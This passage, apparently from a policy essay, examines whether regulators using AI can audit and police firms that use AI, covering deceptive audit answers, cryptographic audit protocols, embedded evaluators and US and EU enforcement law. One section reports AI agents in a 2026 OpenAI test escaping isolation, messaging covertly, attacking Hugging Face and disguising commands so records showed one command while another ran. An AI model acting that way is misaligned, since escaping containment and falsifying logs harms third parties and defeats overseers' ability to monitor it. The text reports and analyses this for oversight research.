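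The study does not measure how much a highly capable auditor could achieve. It defines "compute" as the number of parameters in the detector, which never exceeded 200,000. Unlike these detectors, a regulator's AI could choose new questions based on earlier answers, read technical documents and compare answers. Goyal and colleagues therefore treat their scores as lower bounds on what an auditor with the same resources could do.

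The score of 0.50 needs the same caution. The detector judged manipulated answers one at a time. A better auditor might compare them and notice that Merrow had approved one applicant and refused another who was stronger in every respect. But a firm with equally capable AI could choose false answers that are consistent with one another.

### How a firm can pass a manipulated audit

Merrow might not have to lie during the audit. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies a firm that answers every query truthfully and changes its model afterwards. Because the auditor can repeat its queries, the new model must give the same answers to those, but it can answer any other query differently. If the firm's type of model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, the auditor can learn nothing about one answer from the others.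 The paper proves that no strategy for choosing queries then does better than choosing them at random.

Suppose the regulator tests 1,000 out of 200,000 possible applicants. Merrow could change its decisions on the other 199,000. It makes no difference here which queries the regulator chooses, although a more capable AI would normally help by choosing more revealing ones. The full result applies to extremely flexible models, but in experiments with common types of model, Godinot and colleagues found that the more flexible ones were harder to audit robustly. The regulator could respond by returning at random times, so that Merrow never knows when it is safe to change its decisions.

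*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) considers a firm that lies during the audit. The auditor knows roughly what an honest model's answers would look like and is suspicious of anything else. The paper proves that if the firm knows what the auditor expects, it can choose answers that are both plausible and fair, and the auditor will conclude that the firm is honest and compliant. The proof assumes only that at least one plausible model is fair. If none were, the auditor could fail the firm without testing it.

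With the same tools as the regulator, Merrow can predict what the regulator will find plausible, just as it can test its disguised fees in advance. A private set of cases whose correct answers the regulator already knows would help it, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that such a set can limit how much unfairness a firm can hide.

In practice, firms have also adjusted what regulators see. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 Reuters investigation of Meta's public ad library. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to search for scam ads, then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what it found. The regulators' searches then returned fewer scam ads, and Meta avoided the expense of checking advertisers systematically.

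A few false answers can be enough to hide a violation. Suppose the regulator tests Merrow's model on 200 men and 200 women, and the model approves 60% of the men and 54% of the women. The gap is six points, one more than the law allows. Merrow can pass by reporting two of the refused women as approved. If the regulator knew the true decisions for five of the 400 applicants, it would have only about a 2.5% chance of catching a false answer.

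The protocol that Godinot and colleagues propose hides which queries count.

1. The regulator and Merrow agree on a large set of applications, say 2,000.
2. Merrow records its model's decision on every one and commits to the results with a cryptographic code, so that it cannot alter them later.
3. The regulator retrieves the decisions on a random 400 by private information retrieval, a technique that prevents Merrow from learning which ones it took.

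Merrow could still change ten of the 2,000 decisions and bring the overall gap down to exactly five points. But a random sample of 400 could easily show a gap of six or seven, so to pass reliably Merrow would have to bring the overall gap well below the limit. Each additional change makes the regulator more likely to find one. In tests on three datasets, with a firm that tried to hide half of its unfairness, the protocol often roughly doubled the probability of detection without revealing more answers to the auditor. The retrieval takes milliseconds for small databases.

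Detection remained very unlikely when one group was small. The doubling may also be optimistic, because the calculation uses a number of changes that is enough for the firm to pass, and a clever firm might need fewer. The protocol still depends on evidence from outside the firm. Merrow could label all 2,000 applications with a fairer model than the one its customers face, and the regulator would discover this only by comparing some of the answers with decisions that real applicants received.

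### The investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

Investigators who work inside a company can see much more than auditors who send queries from outside, but the company may still choose what the investigators see. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing whether AI agents could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour.

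Goyal and colleagues cite this investigation, the only external one, as an example of weak authority. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms all of this but also includes details more favourable to OpenAI. The visit was planned for two days, and OpenAI invited the researchers back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. It said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model, so its own researchers could not use it either. METR took no payment apart from computing credits, and reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report noted it.

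METR says that the return visits led it to expand and revise its report significantly. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit it supplied 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

OpenAI also set the scope of the inquiry. It limited the period to 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from the last week. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as the last week alone. The scope excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training since May and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also excluded the causes of the behaviour in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and the quality of the company's own investigation. OpenAI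 published a separate 37-page report on the same day, which METR had not seen in advance and could not verify.

The researchers used about $400,000 worth of credits for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read transcripts that were often millions of tokens long. Sol overlooked a large amount of data for one chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. It had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it had misled its users. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had disguised commands so that the record showed one command while the computer ran another. The cases METR found were obvious, small-scale tests. A better model might have made fewer analytical errors, but it could not have answered questions about periods for which OpenAI supplied no records.

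METR depends on companies to let it in. It acknowledges that, while drafting and editing, it considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, although it stands by its conclusions. A regulator with legal powers would have less reason to worry about this. But according to Goyal and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires developers to report only a narrow class of critical safety incidents, which did not include the attack on Hugging Face.

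### Subpoenas, inspections and whistleblowers

The power to compel access is the best answer to these problems. With a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or give testimony, Merrow's regulator could demand the log of the owner's instructions to the AI. Obedient AI might even improve this evidence, because an owner who would once have hinted to a clerk to make a false entry now has to type the request into a system that may record it. However, a subpoena is of little use if Merrow keeps no log or runs an open-weight model on a private computer. The law could require lenders to keep such logs and treat a missing one as a violation, which would at least make concealment risky.

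Inspections are most useful when the firm does not expect them. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that regulators currently have to notify platforms before an audit, which gives a dishonest firm time to prepare. An official could, within the constitutional limits on inspection, arrive unannounced and copy the model from the server that handles real applications. The regulator could then test the copy as often as it liked without Merrow seeing the queries. It could also send Merrow test applications that look like ordinary ones and use the results to check what Merrow tells its auditors.

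In the earlier example of 100 violations, only about four ended in a penalty when lenders hid the evidence in 90 cases. If inspections and subpoenas uncovered the evidence in 40 cases instead of ten, about 17 violations would end in a penalty with the same AI.

Whistleblowers can tell a regulator which records to ask for. As firms give more work to AI, fewer employees will know what is happening, and those who do may be afraid to speak. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it said were violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones. Such fears would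 make it harder for a regulator to learn what to look for, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

### Embedded evaluators and the pledges of September 2026

An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works inside an AI company with access to its systems and staff. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to having embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. At the end of the month, six companies signed a White House document that included a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. But companies can withhold access that they give voluntarily. Three days before Amodei's pledge, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute.

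The companies and the evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own conclusions and publications, while it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports. Anthropic had named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator in September, but said it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report.

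Both companies have a legitimate reason for caution, since evaluators could carry trade secrets to a competitor. But evaluators may need the same information to judge how dangerous a model is.

OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo's team of six will spend four months there, with access to unreleased models, some of the training data, monitoring records and researchers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. If Apollo learns something from an employee, it must confirm it independently or get a formal statement from OpenAI before publishing it. These terms are better than METR's in August, when OpenAI could redact any non-public information. Still, the blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat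 Embeds Good Evaluators* that they fall short of Altman's promise, because the evaluators do not have the same access as employees.

Even full access would not make Apollo a substitute for a regulator. Its assessment covers whether training encouraged models to subvert their developer's intentions, whether strong tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have tried it in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. An obedient AI that helped OpenAI's managers break the law would pass all four checks, because it would be doing what they intended. An evaluator would have to examine the instructions people gave the AI to find that kind of violation, and a public authority would have to be able to act on the results.

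### Making access compulsory

Some governments have begun to require outside audits. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an Illinois law, SB 315, which will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires companies that sign it to give qualified evaluators adequate access, information and time. Both go further than the American pledges, but a developer that commissions its own audit still has some influence over the auditor. A reader of the LessWrong edition of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* suggested a stronger model, based on how the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents. Companies would have to submit to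 an investigation after a serious enough incident.

A legal right to "adequate access" leaves room for dispute about what is adequate. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify the access, data and computing power for each kind of audit. A law might guarantee regulators many queries to measure the gap in Merrow's approval rates, while leaving the model's internals private. It would have to give them access to the model itself if they needed to check whether Merrow's answers are genuine. Setting access by type of audit would limit the disclosure of trade secrets to audits that require it. This matters because outsiders can use even ordinary query access to copy a model's abilities or extract some of its training data.

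AI developers are harder to check than Merrow. Merrow's borrowers have bank statements, contracts and memories of what happened, so its regulator can check part of the firm's account without access to the firm. If a developer uses an unreleased model only internally, there may be no comparable evidence outside the company, and a regulator without compelled access would then have only the developer's own account.

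## Legal limits on enforcement by AI

Even with good evidence, Merrow's regulator can act only as far as the law allows. This is the fifth premise of the reply, and how well it holds depends on the country. Suppose Merrow is an American company, with the same cap and fees in dollars, and an invented federal agency oversees consumer credit. The agency's AI reads the data lenders file every quarter and produces an alert that, in three months, 2,000 Merrow borrowers paid $90 for an optional budgeting service that only 31 of them ever opened.

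### From the alert to the evidence

The alert itself raises few legal problems, because the AI read only what Merrow had to file. But the alert doesn't prove that borrowers never asked for the service. To prove this, the agency wants Merrow's server logs and the owner's instructions to Merrow's AI.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars unreasonable searches, protects business premises as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. Inspectors can get one without evidence of a particular violation by showing that they chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria. An AI system that ranks every lender in the same way might count as such a plan, though a judge would probably want to know the criteria. The Court has exempted a few closely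 regulated industries from the warrant requirement, including gun dealing and mining, but in 2015 it refused to add hotels. Unless judges also exempted lending, officials who arrived unannounced to copy Merrow's model would probably need a warrant.

An administrative subpoena is usually easier to justify. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the agency needs legal authority for its inquiry, and its request must be reasonably definite and seek relevant records. The agency does not need to suspect Merrow of anything, so Merrow cannot defeat the request just by showing that the alert was unreliable. A company, unlike a person, also cannot withhold records because they would incriminate it. But most agencies have to ask a court to enforce a subpoena, and Merrow can argue there that the request is too burdensome. AI weakens that argument, because a firm whose system can collect a million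 messages overnight will struggle to claim that collecting them is impractical.

The agency might also want to compare Merrow's files with other government records. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits what federal agencies may disclose about individuals. A 1988 amendment added safeguards for computer matching in benefit programmes, including independent verification before an agency cuts someone's payments. These rules do not cover companies, so they protect Merrow's borrowers but not Merrow itself.

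Tax records have stronger protection. Section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code makes the returns of people and companies confidential, and the tax authority may share them only where the Code allows it. The Code has no general exception for a civil regulator checking a lender's accounts. If Merrow described the $90 as loan income to the tax authority and as payment for budgeting help to the credit agency, the contradiction would expose it, but the credit agency's AI might never see both descriptions. The agency could demand a copy of the return from Merrow itself, but that would alert Merrow to what the agency was looking for. An executive order of March 2025 told agencies to share unclassified records more freely, but it cannot override section 6103.

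Removing such barriers has risks too. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* describes a hypothetical system that merges purchased data, camera footage, intelligence and forms filed with different agencies, all lawfully obtained by the government. The system would identify possible crimes, get warrants for more information and decide whether to recommend prosecution. It would probably find thousands of unknown crimes, but a malicious government could use it to scrutinise opponents and ignore allies. The essay proposes that Congress prohibit AI in designated high-risk areas, such as criminal investigations, unless Congress has approved the specific system. Many federal agencies could be exempt, so an ordinary credit regulator might not need such approval.

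### From the evidence to a decision

Suppose the logs show that Merrow's software added the service without a click, and 180 of the 200 borrowers officials interview say they never wanted it. The agency then has to explain its decision in a way a court can review. Judges ask whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and connected it to its conclusion. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), they consider the reasons the agency gave at the time, not better ones its lawyers think of later.

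An order that cited only a high score from the agency's model would probably fail this test. The agency can avoid the problem by treating the alert as a lead. If the logs and interviews support the decision, the agency does not have to defend the model. But if it relies on the model to classify the other 1,800 fees, it must show that the classifications are accurate.

Asking a language model to explain its own output may not solve this. Caputo warns that the model can produce a plausible explanation that played no part in producing the result. To reduce that risk, officials could check every cited fact against the record and test whether the claimed reason changes the result in similar cases.

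The Constitution also requires the government to give people and companies due process before it deprives them of property. This usually means notice of the accusation and a chance to answer it. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, courts decide what kind of hearing is necessary by weighing the importance of what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the cost to the government. The Court decided that officials could stop Eldridge's benefits after a written review, because he could get a full hearing later.

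A simplified calculation illustrates this balance. Suppose the credit agency suspends the licences of 100 small lenders while it investigates them, each suspension costs the lender $50,000, and five of the lenders are innocent. If a hearing before each suspension would spare four of those five, the hearings would prevent $200,000 in wrongful losses. At $5,000 each, they would cost $500,000, and a court might accept a cheaper procedure. If AI cut the cost to $1,000 each, the total would be $100,000, and the agency would find it much harder to justify refusing them. Courts do not apply the test as arithmetic, but they could require more procedure from agencies as it becomes cheaper.

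American law is less definite about whether the agency must disclose that AI flagged Merrow. In *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommends that agencies notifying a regulated person of an action say so if an algorithm provided "a meaningful basis" for it. It also recommends that agencies list such tools on their websites, with the sources and nature of the data, train staff to assess the results before relying on them, and give people a way to complain.

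These recommendations are not binding, and the Trump administration has since replaced some of the federal AI policy they relied on. Disclosure also makes detection harder. If Merrow learns that the agency looks for services that borrowers never open, it can have its software open them. ACUS accommodates this concern, because it recommends describing a tool and its data, not publishing the model.

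No general rule of American law requires a human to make every decision, but statutes usually assign decisions to particular officials, who remain responsible for what they sign. That responsibility can become nominal. An official who approves 400 alerts in an eight-hour day spends an average of 72 seconds on each, which is too little to read a loan file. Caputo suggests auditing such approvals at random and recording how often each official rejects the AI's recommendation. An official who never rejects one is probably not reviewing the cases.

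### Fines, refunds and juries

Until recently, the agency might have held its own trial and fined Merrow. The Supreme Court restricted that practice in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). The Securities and Exchange Commission had accused George Jarkesy, who ran two investment funds, of misleading investors. It brought the case before one of its own administrative judges in 2013, and in 2020 it ordered him and his firm to pay $300,000. In such proceedings, the Commission's enforcement division prosecuted, and the Commission itself presided, found the facts and could admit evidence that an ordinary court would exclude.

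The Court held that Jarkesy had a right to a jury under the Seventh Amendment, which preserves jury trials in many civil cases. It ruled this way mainly because the fine was meant to punish and deter, not to compensate investors, and historically only courts that used juries could impose such penalties. The accusations were also closely related to traditional fraud, which supported this conclusion.

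Merrow could make the same argument, since its false entries resemble fraud and a fine would punish it. The agency may be able to order refunds without a jury, because judges sitting alone could traditionally make a defendant return money obtained unjustly. But refunds on the 2,000 loans would total $180,000, the same amount Merrow took. If Merrow only has to repay that amount when caught, it can expect to profit from the false fee as long as it has some chance of not being caught.

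The jury right has an exception for "public rights", a category that the Supreme Court has never fully defined. It includes revenue collection, immigration, tariffs and the granting of public benefits. A tax authority may therefore be able to penalise Merrow without a jury where a credit regulator would need one. Officials can also stop a borrower's benefits without a jury, although they need one to fine the lender. An agency that wanted quick results from its AI would face fewer legal obstacles if it used the system against borrowers rather than lenders.

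In June 2026 the Court limited the effect of *Jarkesy*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered four mobile phone companies to pay about $196 million in total for failing to protect customers' location data. The Court ruled 8–1 that the FCC could issue these orders without a jury because they were not binding. A company that refuses to pay faces no interest or penalty, and the FCC cannot use the unpaid order against it in other proceedings. To collect, the Department of Justice has to sue within five years and prove the case from the beginning, before a jury if the company wants one. The FCC's findings have no effect in that trial.

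The ruling lets regulators use AI on many cases without a jury in each one. The credit agency's system could help staff assemble the evidence and draft an order, and many firms might pay to avoid an expensive trial and bad publicity. But Merrow could wait to be sued. The Congressional Research Service notes that more companies may now do so, and that the Department of Justice might decline some cases because of limited resources or different priorities. Other commentators expect the department's work to increase only slightly.

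At least eleven other federal statutes have similar procedures, but the ruling does not automatically cover every agency. Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* points out that the Court relied partly on a statute that explicitly gave a right to a jury before the government could enforce the penalties. Congress could add such a right to other statutes, let firms choose between an agency hearing and a jury, or allow more agencies to bring their own suits.

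### Disputes over what the law means

The false budgeting fee clearly breaks the cap. The membership scheme, in which borrowers pay $90 to Merrow's sister company, is a harder case because the agency has to show that the payment counts as a charge on the loan. For forty years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may still find the agency's reasoning persuasive.

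This reduces the benefit of using AI to find loopholes. The agency might use its system to identify the membership scheme before Merrow does and announce that such payments count towards the cap, but a court could disagree. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court also held that a statute giving appeals courts exclusive power to review certain agency orders did not bind trial courts to the agency's interpretation in later civil enforcement cases. A firm might therefore contest an interpretation years after the agency adopted it.

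Congress can avoid much of this uncertainty by expressly giving the agency power to define a "charge". Courts must then respect Congress's choice, within constitutional limits. For matters of great economic or political significance, however, the Supreme Court requires clear authorisation from Congress. A regulator that claimed power under an old consumer statute to inspect every lender's AI might fail that test.

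Not all of the recent rulings restrict agencies. Caputo notes that in 2025 the Court told judges to give substantial deference to agencies' choices about the scope of environmental reviews, and upheld a broad grant of power to the FCC. Caputo's explanation is that the justices want government to be simple enough for outsiders to understand and hold responsible. If that is right, a complicated AI system that nobody outside the agency can examine may do badly in court, even if its results are accurate.

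### European protections

European law deals with automated decisions more directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for explicit consent, some contracts, and decisions authorised by a law with suitable safeguards. The article protects people, not companies, so Merrow's owner might invoke it against a personal fine, but Merrow could not.

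Having an official approve every result may not avoid the EU's restrictions on automated decisions. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it in deciding whether to lend. By analogy, a regulator's risk score for an individual could also count as an automated decision if officials almost always follow it. In February 2025 the same court held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data. If a company claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or authority, which weighs the competing interests.

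These cases constrain firms as well. If Merrow used a model to refuse applicants in Europe, it would owe them protections that its regulator does not owe Merrow. The EU's AI Act has a similar result. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or decide their eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. Public bodies that use high-risk systems will have to assign trained people to oversee them, assess the effects on fundamental rights and register their use. Lenders that score applicants will also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights. Most of these duties do not yet apply. A tool that checks lenders' records for false fees is probably not classed as high-risk, so Merrow's credit model may face stricter rules than the regulator's AI.

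The best-known European judgment against automated detection concerned SyRI, a Dutch system for finding fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. Authorities could combine up to 17 categories of data, including people's work, debts, housing and education. A risk model then flagged people for investigation. The government used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods, did not disclose the model or its risk indicators, and did not routinely tell people that it had analysed their data.

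In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. They objected that neither the court nor the people affected could verify how the system worked, and that the law had too few safeguards to justify the intrusion.

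The Dutch government had argued that people could adapt their behaviour to avoid detection if it published the model, and Merrow's regulator would have the same concern. The SyRI ruling does not require a regulator to give Merrow its detection model. Companies have weaker privacy rights than people, and a court or independent auditor could examine the model confidentially. But if the regulator secretly combined data about Merrow's borrowers, it could face the same objection the Dutch government did.

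### Who benefits from procedure

These rules support an objection to the idea that regulators can oversee companies that use AI by using AI themselves. Merrow can use its system to invent a fee in an afternoon, without giving anyone reasons or a hearing. But the regulator has to justify its demands for records, explain its findings, give Merrow a chance to answer and perhaps convince a jury. Merrow can invoke each of these protections, and AI makes it easier to do so.

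Suppose the agency takes four months to confirm the alert, six to enforce its subpoena, and two to notify Merrow and consider its answer, and the Department of Justice then takes 24 months to win at trial. If AI cut the first step to one week, the case would still take more than 32 months. At 500 false fees a month, Merrow would collect over $1.4 million in that time. A court order to stop charging the fee could reduce the damage considerably, because a judge can issue one without a jury and, in urgent cases, before the trial.

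The objection overstates how free firms are. Besides the European duties, American law requires lenders to give applicants the specific reasons they were refused credit, even if a complex model made the decision. Governments can impose similar duties, such as the requirement suggested earlier that firms obtain a signed request for each optional service. A missing request would be easy to prove to a jury. The procedural rules are also justified, because errors in automated enforcement have seriously harmed people who could not easily fight back.

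The law also gives agencies considerable freedom in investigating and choosing cases, where AI is likely to help them most. Courts rarely let a firm stop an investigation before the agency has reached a final decision. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), they also generally do not review a decision not to enforce. In that case, prisoners sentenced to death had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use in lethal injections of drugs it had approved only for medical purposes, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court reasoned that agencies have to decide how to use limited resources and are better placed than judges to set priorities.

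The credit agency can therefore use AI to rank 10,000 lenders and open 20 cases without the delay of a hearing on the ranking. But the same discretion makes it hard for borrowers to object if officials ignore the alert about Merrow, and hard for a firm to prove that the agency is investigating it for political reasons.

### Whether existing law can accommodate algorithms

In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that agencies can use machine learning widely without new constitutional doctrines. They reason that an algorithm does not take over the power Congress gave the agency, because officials choose the algorithm's goal. An agency can satisfy due process by showing that the system is accurate and giving people a suitable way to contest its results. It can also explain the system's purpose, data and testing without describing every calculation inside the model.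 They do not think every use is permissible, and they expect agencies to need expert staff and careful oversight.

Their argument fits an AI that sorts loan files for disguised fees, because officials can state the goal precisely and measure the errors. It is less convincing for an AI agent that plans an investigation, interprets the statute and drafts the agency's reasons, since officials may not have specified the choices it makes. Courts have also not always accepted general evidence of accuracy. In 2017 a federal judge in Texas let teachers pursue a due-process claim because their school district scored their performance with a company's secret software and they could not check the scores, on which their jobs could depend.

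American law lets the public comment when an agency makes general rules, and gives a person a hearing when an agency decides an individual case. Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) argues that software can make rules and decide cases without either protection. Programmers may change a policy by mistake when they turn it into code, and the system then applies the altered rule to everyone. Citron reported that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system.

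A hearing may not correct such errors, because the hearing officer may trust the computer and the person affected cannot see how it reached its result. Citron proposed that systems record the facts and rules behind each decision. Hearing officers would have to explain in detail why they relied on the computer, and agencies would test their software and let the public inspect it. A benefits claimant needs these safeguards more than Merrow, which can hire experts and lawyers. But Merrow would use an unexplained error in the agency's software to discredit a sound case against it.

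### Review based on audits

Caputo's proposal would turn some of Citron's concerns into conditions for judicial support. An agency that relied on AI to make rules or decide cases would keep a "Model and System Dossier" recording what the system does, where its data came from, how accurate it is for different groups, how testers tried to make it fail and which official is responsible. The dossier would also log every change to the system and any limits the supplier places on inspection. Higher stakes would require more detail, so a tool that only sorted mail would need little.

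Some updates would require more than an entry in the log. Suppose the agency uses a model to decide whether borrowers freely chose a service, and after an update the model rejects borrowers' consent twice as often. Lenders would then face a different rule in practice, even though the written rule had not changed. Under Caputo's proposal, the agency would have to announce such a change and explain its expected effects. This would be quicker than a full public consultation and would prevent the unannounced rule changes that Citron described.

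In return, courts would practise "deference to audit". If the agency had completed its dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent verification, judges would presume that the technical part of its decision was reasonable. The agency's auditors would share the checking with outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress. Merrow could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a high error rate for one type of loan, but a general complaint that AI is unreliable would not be enough.

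The proposal could make procedure cheaper because one audit can support many decisions. A $600,000 audit costs $600 per decision if the agency makes 1,000 decisions with the system, and $6 if it makes 100,000. But if the agency changes its model every month and each version needs a new audit, the cost per decision rises to $72 for 100,000 decisions over a year. Caputo accepts that the plan fails if auditing costs grow as fast as the systems' complexity, because the dossier would then just add paperwork. Agencies have not yet tested this on a large scale.

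A detailed dossier could also help Merrow, which might use the list of the model's known weaknesses to challenge the agency or design the next disguise. Caputo suggests that courts protect suppliers' trade secrets by showing them only to the judge and, where appropriate, the other side's experts. Similar limits could protect sensitive detection methods, although Merrow's experts would still learn something about them.

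Deference to audit would help little with large fines. In a trial like the one available to the phone companies, the jury decides the facts afresh and owes no deference to the agency. An audit might persuade jurors that the AI is reliable, but they could still reject the AI's conclusions. The proposal would help more with decisions that agencies can make themselves, such as whether a lender meets the conditions of its licence.

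## Why equal tools may not give equal power in court

An agency that has lawfully gathered good evidence can still lose its case against Merrow, or win without changing how Merrow behaves. The sixth premise of the reply is that the regulator wins and that the penalty deters. Power here means the chance of changing the other side's conduct, so a regulator that wins every case but collects trivial fines has little power, while one that seldom goes to court may have a great deal if firms obey because they expect to lose.

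### How likely a penalty has to be

A firm that cares only about money will comply when the probability of a penalty, multiplied by its size, is at least as large as the gain from breaking the rule. If p is the probability, F the penalty and G the gain, the condition is

p × F ≥ G.

The EU's AI Act gives a real figure for F. A provider of general-purpose AI, such as the developer of a large language model, faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose a developer gains 1% of its turnover by breaking a rule and expects the maximum fine if it loses. If that maximum is 3% of turnover, the probability of a penalty must reach one third for the expected fine to cancel the gain. The €15 million maximum is harsher for a small developer. It equals 15% of a €100 million turnover, so a probability of one in fifteen is enough.

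The threshold falls to a quarter if the developer also has to hand back its gain, as in the inspection model described earlier. It rises if the violation lasts, because the cap refers to a single year's turnover. A developer that gains 1% a year for three years before anyone penalises it has already gained enough to cover the whole fine. Delaying the fine also raises the threshold. If the developer discounts future costs at 7% a year, a 3% fine paid in ten years is worth about 1.5% today, and the threshold rises to about two thirds.

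The probability p covers every step from discovery to collection. If a regulator detects 60% of violations, it has to win and collect in at least 56% of those cases for p to reach one third. Equal tools might help the regulator with both detection and enforcement, but in court Merrow's AI works directly against it.

### A contest with budgets of 1 and 10

In a simple model of a court case, each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If the regulator puts in R units and Merrow puts in M, the regulator wins with probability

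R / (R + M).

As an illustration, not an estimate of what happens in any real court, suppose the regulator has a budget of 1 and Merrow has 10. How AI changes the regulator's chances depends on how it adds to those budgets.

| Effect of AI | Regulator's effort | Merrow's effort | Regulator's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Multiplies both efforts by 20 | 20 | 200 | 9% |
| Adds 20 units to each | 21 | 30 | 41% |
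| Multiplies both by 20, but effort above 30 units is useless | 20 | 30 | 40% |

If AI makes each lawyer 20 times as productive, the side with more lawyers keeps its whole advantage. If AI instead does work that would otherwise need lawyers, adding 20 units to each side, the regulator gains much more than Merrow because it started with only one. With a 41% chance of the regulator winning in court, the developer in the example above would comply as long as the regulator took at least 81% of violations to court. If that chance were 9%, the developer would break the rule even if the regulator took every violation to court.

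The second result assumes that both sides buy the same amount of AI. If Merrow runs ten times as many agents, AI adds 200 units to its effort and only 20 to the regulator's, and the regulator's chance drops back to 9%. The computing budgets compared earlier therefore matter in court too, unless extra effort eventually stops helping. It may, because a judge can absorb only so many arguments about one loan fee, and once both sides have made all the good ones, Merrow's remaining agents can add little.

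The model also does not account for which side is right. If the agency had a copy of the owner's written instruction to disguise the fee, and this made each unit of its effort count ten times as much, its chance of winning would be 50% even with the original budgets. Access to evidence may therefore help the regulator more in court than a larger team of AI lawyers would.

### Repeat players on both sides

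Research on who wins lawsuits gives a rough test of the model. Galanter, in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), distinguished "repeat players", who fight many similar cases, from "one-shotters", who rarely go to court. A finance company that sues a debtor is a repeat player against a one-shotter. It writes the contract with disputes in mind, knows the court staff, and can lose one case without much harm. It can also settle cases that might set a bad precedent and fight those likely to set a good one. The debtor usually just wants to get out of the case.

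AI could reduce some of these advantages, particularly expertise and record-keeping. But it is unlikely to make a borrower as indifferent as the company to losing a single case, or to give the borrower any reason to spend money on a precedent that will help only later borrowers.

Merrow and its regulator are both repeat players. Galanter expected such pairs to avoid court when they need each other's continued cooperation, but he treated government as a special case because a firm cannot stop dealing with it. When two repeat players do litigate, he expected them to spend heavily on shaping the rules and to appeal often. He cites research on car manufacturers and their dealers, in which a manufacturer could afford $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because the ruling would guide its future dealings. Merrow might likewise spend far more on its defence than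 a single fine would cost.

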